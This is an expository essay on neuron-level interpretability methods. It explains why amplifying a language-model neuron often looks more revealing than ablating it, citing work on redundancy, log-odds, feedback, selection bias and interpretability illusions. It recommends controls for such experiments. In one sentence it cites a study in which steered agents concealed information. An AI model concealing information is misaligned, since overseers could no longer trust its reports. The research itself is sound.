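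*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) compared a small Qwen model's residual stream on eight philosophical sentences and eight neutral ones. The difference between the two averages was only 4.3 percent of the stream's typical length. On the same scale, doses between 0.3 and 1.25 are 7 to 29 times as large as that difference.

If the size of the change explains the contrast, changes of equal size should have similar effects in both directions. Dai and colleagues found this when they zeroed and doubled the same neurons. Ablation should also have a large effect when a component contributes a lot, as it does with the super weight. According to Liu, the super weight accounts for 95 to 99 percent of the stream's length at the start of a text, and removing it ruins the model's writing. Liu also uses size to explain why Herring and colleagues (2026) got different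 results from ablating neurons and from steering strongly with them.

A small change can still matter if later layers are sensitive to it. Arora and colleagues could change the model's top answer for most of their questions by scaling one neuron to somewhere between zero and twice its usual value. So ablation doesn't always have a small effect, and the size of the change can't fully explain why amplifying often looks clearer.

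### A silent neuron has nothing to remove

Most neurons do little at most tokens. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) sampled 400 neurons in Microsoft's model Phi-2. The median neuron had a positive value at only 7.6 percent of tokens, compared with 48 percent in a network with random weights. In a reply of 160 tokens, such a neuron would be positive about 12 times. Phi-2's activation function keeps negative values close to zero, so switching the neuron off would change little at the other 148 tokens.

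Averaging over ordinary text then hides any effect. If removing a neuron halves the probability of the correct token at one position in a thousand, the loss there rises by about 0.69, but the average loss rises by only 0.0007. Clamping the neuron at a high value affects all thousand positions.

This explanation predicts that ablation will have clearer effects on prompts where the neuron is active.

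The evidence on active prompts comes from *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026). They searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons that influence the same predictions, and tested each group only on prompts where at least one member was among the most influential neurons in its layer. One group of six neurons helps the model choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". The researchers switched these six off at the final "an" of 8,000 prompts. The probability of the model's original first choice changed by 0.42 on average, from a starting average of 0.57. Given "Diagnostic services play an", for example, the model changed its first choice from "essential" to "crucial", which is ungrammatical after "an". Switching off six random neurons usually had almost no effect.

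On ordinary text, where few words follow "an", the same ablation would have looked much weaker.

### Other neurons supply the same content

Shilov and colleagues also tested how the six neurons work together. They switched off almost all the other MLP neurons in the same six layers, then tried every subset of the six on 100 prompts. They measured the change in the model's predictions with KL divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities stay the same and grows the more they change. They label each neuron by its layer and number.

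| Neurons kept from the group | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All except L14:11888 and L5:3846 | 0.65 |
| All except those two and L12:14182 | 2.20 |
| Only L14:11888 | 0.68 |
| Only L14:11888 and L5:3846 | 0.07 |
| None | 4.56 |

Neuron L14:11888 produces most of the group's effect when the other five are switched off. But switching off only this neuron barely changes the predictions, because the other five can replace it. A researcher who tested it only by ablation would wrongly conclude that it was unimportant.

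If overlap between neurons explains why ablating one has little effect, removing several together should do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects. In the table, removing L14:11888 or L5:3846 alone raises the divergence by at most 0.01, but removing both raises it by 0.59. Self-repair, in which later parts of the model compensate for the removed neurons, can further weaken the effect of ablation.

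Amplification avoids this problem because it adds more of the content instead of taking away one of several sources.

Overlap varies widely between groups. Shilov and colleagues found another group that copies a name or other item from earlier in the text. Removing one neuron, L23:6134, from that group raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Most of the other MLP neurons in those layers were already off, so this may overstate the neuron's importance in the intact model. But it shows that removing one neuron can have a clear effect when little else can perform the same function.

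### A rare topic has more room to rise than to fall

If a model mentions ghosts in 1 percent of its texts, amplifying a neuron might raise that to 60 percent, but switching it off can lower it only to 0. Most readers would notice only the rise. Even without an intervention, about 37 percent of 100-text samples would contain no ghosts, and a researcher would need about 300 texts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one.

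Percentages can therefore make two equally strong effects look very different. A fairer scale is the logarithm of the odds,

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of texts with the topic. Going from 1 to 60 percent raises the log-odds by 5. Lowering them by 5 would take the share from 1 percent to about 0.007 percent, or one text in 15,000. The two changes are equally large in log-odds, but nobody would see the second one by reading samples.

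If this explanation is right, whether amplification or suppression has the clearer effect should depend on what the model does without intervention. Suppression should look stronger when a topic already appears in nearly every text, and neither should look stronger when it appears in half of them. The studies that both amplified and suppressed the same neurons mostly fit this pattern, since the clearer effect usually came from moving the model away from what it was already doing.

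Ablation can also make something more common. Shilov and colleagues found two neurons in layer 29 that suppress the word "fraction" and related forms. After the words "we could conceivably give", the model gave "fractions" a probability of 21 percent. Switching off both neurons raised this to 74 percent. The effect is easy to see because the neurons had been suppressing the word, which left its probability plenty of room to rise.

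### Steered words invite more of the same

Once amplifying a neuron has led the model to mention a ghost, the model is likely to mention it again even if the amplification has little further effect. If this feedback contributes to the result, the effect should grow as the text gets longer and may continue after the amplification stops.

The neuron that switches Qwen3-4B to Chinese fits this prediction, since the model usually kept writing in Chinese after Liu stopped pushing. Feedback explains why the effect lasts but not how it begins, because a strong enough push changes the first token.

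Feedback alone doesn't necessarily favour amplification. Suppose a model writes ten sentences. Each sentence has a 1 percent chance of introducing ghosts, and once they appear, the model stays on that topic. Amplifying the neuron raises the chance to 5 percent, and switching it off lowers the chance to 0.

| | Expected change without feedback | Expected change with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Push | +0.40 sentences | +1.84 sentences |
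| Ablation | −0.10 sentences | −0.53 sentences |

Feedback makes both effects about five times larger. The push looks clearer because its effect was larger to begin with, and an increase of nearly two sentences is easier to notice than a decrease of half a sentence.

The text a model reads can also counteract steering. In *Nothing to Declare*, letting the steered agents share messages reduced concealment in four of the five tasks.

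Feedback can create differences that have nothing to do with the neuron. Jones studied a loop in which a language model reads the probability-weighted average of its own possible next tokens. The loop either repeated itself or behaved chaotically, depending on the strength of a steering vector and on the temperature, which controls how evenly the model spreads probability over tokens. Running the same prompts in different batches, which introduces tiny rounding differences, changed the text in 173 of 192 chaotic runs and 7 of 192 repeating ones. Jones's loop differs from ordinary writing because the model doesn't choose a word or keep a growing text. But it shows why a different reply after ablation doesn't prove that the neuron mattered, since removing almost anything might change the text if tiny rounding differences can.

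### People choose the striking cases

A neuron that makes a chatbot claim to be a smallpox virus is a better example to share than one whose removal changes nothing. Even careful researchers often search many neurons for one that has a strong effect when amplified, then test that neuron in other ways, so the selection already favours amplification.

The bias can appear even when no neuron has any effect. Suppose a researcher amplifies 1,000 such neurons, and random differences between texts give each measured effect a standard deviation of 1 point. The largest measured increase will be about 3.2 points on average. If the researcher then ablates that neuron, the measured effect on new texts will average zero. The neuron will seem to affect the text only when amplified, even though neither intervention has an effect.

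If an upward effect comes from selection, it will shrink on new prompts. The bias should also reverse if researchers choose neurons because removing them has a large effect. Shilov and colleagues chose their groups this way, and some of their ablations have very clear effects. They also checked how often a large search finds something by chance. Their groups explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 percent of new prompts, compared with 3 percent for a random baseline.

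Selection can't explain every strong effect of amplifying a neuron. The neuron that Chawla and Dhiman chose for making a character distant kept its effect on new prompts and had a stronger effect than the random neurons they tested. Selection alone may explain an isolated example that wasn't tested this way.

### What each result establishes

If pushing along a neuron's output vector brings out a topic, the vector can produce that topic, though possibly in a state the model would never reach by itself. If removing a neuron changes the output, the model needed it on those inputs. If removal has no effect, the model didn't need the neuron there, but it may need it on other inputs or when similar neurons are missing.

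Researchers often describe these two results as showing that a neuron is "sufficient" or "necessary". But "sufficient" can refer to two different experiments. In one, the researcher raises a neuron's value while the rest of the model keeps working. In the other, the researcher keeps a few neurons at their ordinary values and removes many of the others. Shilov and colleagues used the second test, which gives better evidence about how the model normally works because it doesn't push any neuron to an unusual value. However, it still leaves attention and all the other layers in place.

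*Sparse Transformer* (2026) applied both this test and ablation to a model built for interpretability research, using 16 prompts in the style of simple children's stories. A median of 12 neurons was enough to keep at least 95 percent of the target word's original probability. Removing 20 such neurons per prompt lowered that probability to a fifth of its original value or less in 11 of the 16 cases. For words such as "mirror", much of the probability remained even though a small set of neurons could reproduce the prediction. The researchers attribute this to redundant pathways. In their main example, removing 11 random neurons left 99.8 percent of the probability of "eat".

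Neither result shows that a neuron stores the concept by itself. When Liu pushed the language neuron, the intervention added the same vector at every token, but the model still wrote varied Chinese words and answered the question. The vocabulary, grammar and facts had to come from the rest of the model. Liu argues that such neurons select a behaviour that the model can already produce. The neuron that replaces addition with multiplication doesn't need to store the fact that 3 × 4 is 12, because other parts of the model can work that out. The evidence for this view comes from only a handful of neurons, but the basic point applies more widely, because one fixed vector can't specify every word of a varied reply.

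Biologists have a similar problem when they stimulate or destroy brain cells. In *"Necessary and Sufficient" in Biology Is Not Necessarily Necessary* (2018), Yoshihara and Yoshihara object to calling cells "necessary and sufficient" for a behaviour just because silencing them stops it and stimulating them triggers it. The two experiments test different conditions, and the stimulated cells still need the rest of a working animal to produce the behaviour. They recommend calling such cells "indispensable" and "inducing" instead, and explaining what each experiment shows. In those terms, a neuron that changes the text only when amplified is inducing but not indispensable.

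### Detecting a topic and producing it

Pushing along a neuron's output vector bypasses its input weights, so the result doesn't show whether or when the neuron would normally be active in that kind of text.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, separate "input features", which detect patterns in the text, from "output features", which influence what the model writes. They studied features from sparse autoencoders in two Gemma 2 models, not neurons. For each feature, they first listed the 20 tokens that its vector promotes most directly. They then gave it two scores:

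1. The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the feature most strongly that also appear in this list.
2. For the output score, they amplified the feature strongly after the words "In my experience," and found the highest-ranked token from the list. They multiplied its probability by a factor that is close to 1 for tokens near the top of the model's ranking and falls towards 0 near the bottom. They then subtracted the same quantity without the push.

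Features rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. Those in early layers mostly had high input scores, and those in late layers mostly had high output scores. One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Amplifying it moderately had no relevant effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as though "primary" had just appeared in the text. A feature for hair in layer 22 had a low input score and a high output score, and amplifying it by the right amount produced readable text about a girl's messy hair.

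Without filtering, the generated texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from a feature's list. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9, the average rose to between 1.1 and 1.4. Random sets of features of the same size gave no significant improvement. Some of the increase from filtering by score is expected, because the score is itself measured by amplifying the feature. But the score is based on one prompt and one predicted token, and it helped to predict the results for texts of up to 20 tokens on 50 other prompts.

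*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in a study whose features included 2,560 MLP neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers wrote some descriptions from the texts that activated a feature and others from the tokens it promoted. They then amplified the feature and two random ones, and asked another language model which of the three resulting sets of texts matched the description. Descriptions based on activating texts did worse on this test than those based on promoted tokens, in some cases by a wide margin, but they were better at predicting what would activate the feature. Descriptions that combined both did best overall.

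One feature in their paper was active on phrases about business competition and bidding, and promoted words for war. In normal use it probably helps the model write phrases such as "bidding war" and "trade war". Someone who amplified it while the model wrote about gardening could easily call it a war feature and miss the business context that normally activates it.

### When an intervention opens an unused path

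An intervention can also change the output through a part of the model that didn't previously contribute to it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes this problem in experiments that take part of a model's internal state on one prompt, along a chosen direction, and insert it into the same place on another prompt.

In a simple case with two neurons, neuron A is −1 on prompts about Italy and 1 on prompts about France, but it has no effect on the answer. Neuron B is 0 on all of these prompts, though raising it would make the answer "Paris". A researcher picks the direction halfway between A and B and copies the component along it from a prompt about France into a prompt about Italy.

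| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Italian prompt | −1 | 0 |
| French prompt | 1 | 0 |
| Italian prompt after the intervention | 0 | 1 |

The intervention changes the answer to "Paris". A supplies the information about the country and B produces the effect, although B is never active on either prompt. The direction therefore only seems to represent the country, which Makelov and colleagues call an interpretability illusion.

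Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reply that this definition is too broad, because explanations that most researchers would accept can also count as illusions. They attribute the cases that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how those researchers trained and evaluated their directions.

Testing A and B separately avoids this mixture. Clamping A does nothing, which correctly shows that A doesn't influence the answer. Clamping B changes the answer, but a researcher could still wrongly conclude that the model normally uses B to name capitals. Recording B's values on ordinary prompts would reveal the mistake.

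A strong push on one neuron might also activate others that would normally stay silent. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* identified a direction in the residual stream that stays much the same from text to text. Changing how far the stream points along it activated or silenced many MLP neurons, far more than equally large changes in other directions. If a neuron's output vector points along such a direction, amplifying the neuron could affect much of the model, and we could then learn little about the neuron itself from the new text.

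### When amplification is good evidence

Amplification still provides evidence that neither observation nor ablation can. If amplifying a neuron that responds to ships reliably makes the model write about ships on unrelated prompts, correlation alone can't explain the result. Amplification can also reveal what a neuron such as L14:11888 contributes when ablating it alone shows no effect, because other neurons with the same function can't mask the effect of amplifying it.

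The neuron also adds multiples of this vector in normal use, so the vector isn't arbitrary. If a small increase within the neuron's usual range makes the word "ship" slightly more likely, and larger increases make it steadily more likely, then a text full of ships probably exaggerates something the neuron normally does. If the effect appears only at values the neuron never reaches, that conclusion has much less support.

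Several controls make the evidence stronger:

- Use values from the neuron's natural range. Researchers can record its values on ordinary text and start there before trying larger ones. *Nothing to Declare* made its result easier to interpret by reporting that its push was far outside the values seen without steering.
- Compare neurons at equal doses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues instead adjusted each push until it changed the model's next-token predictions by the same total amount, which tests whether the change fits the description and not merely whether it is large.
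- Push random neurons from the same layer, and more than a handful of them. If none of 300 random neurons has the effect, fewer than about 1 percent of the layer's neurons are likely to have it.
- Push along random directions of the same length, the control missing from the *Neuron Persona Library*.
- Push in both directions, preferably from a starting point with room to move either way.
- Test new prompts after fixing the neuron, the dose and the scoring method. Some of these prompts should concern subjects where the topic would normally be out of place, and others should leave the model undecided between two likely answers.

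If an effect passes these tests, researchers can then ablate the neuron on prompts where it is strongly active. If nothing changes, they can ablate it together with other neurons that add similar vectors, to test whether removing the group has an effect that removing any one neuron does not.
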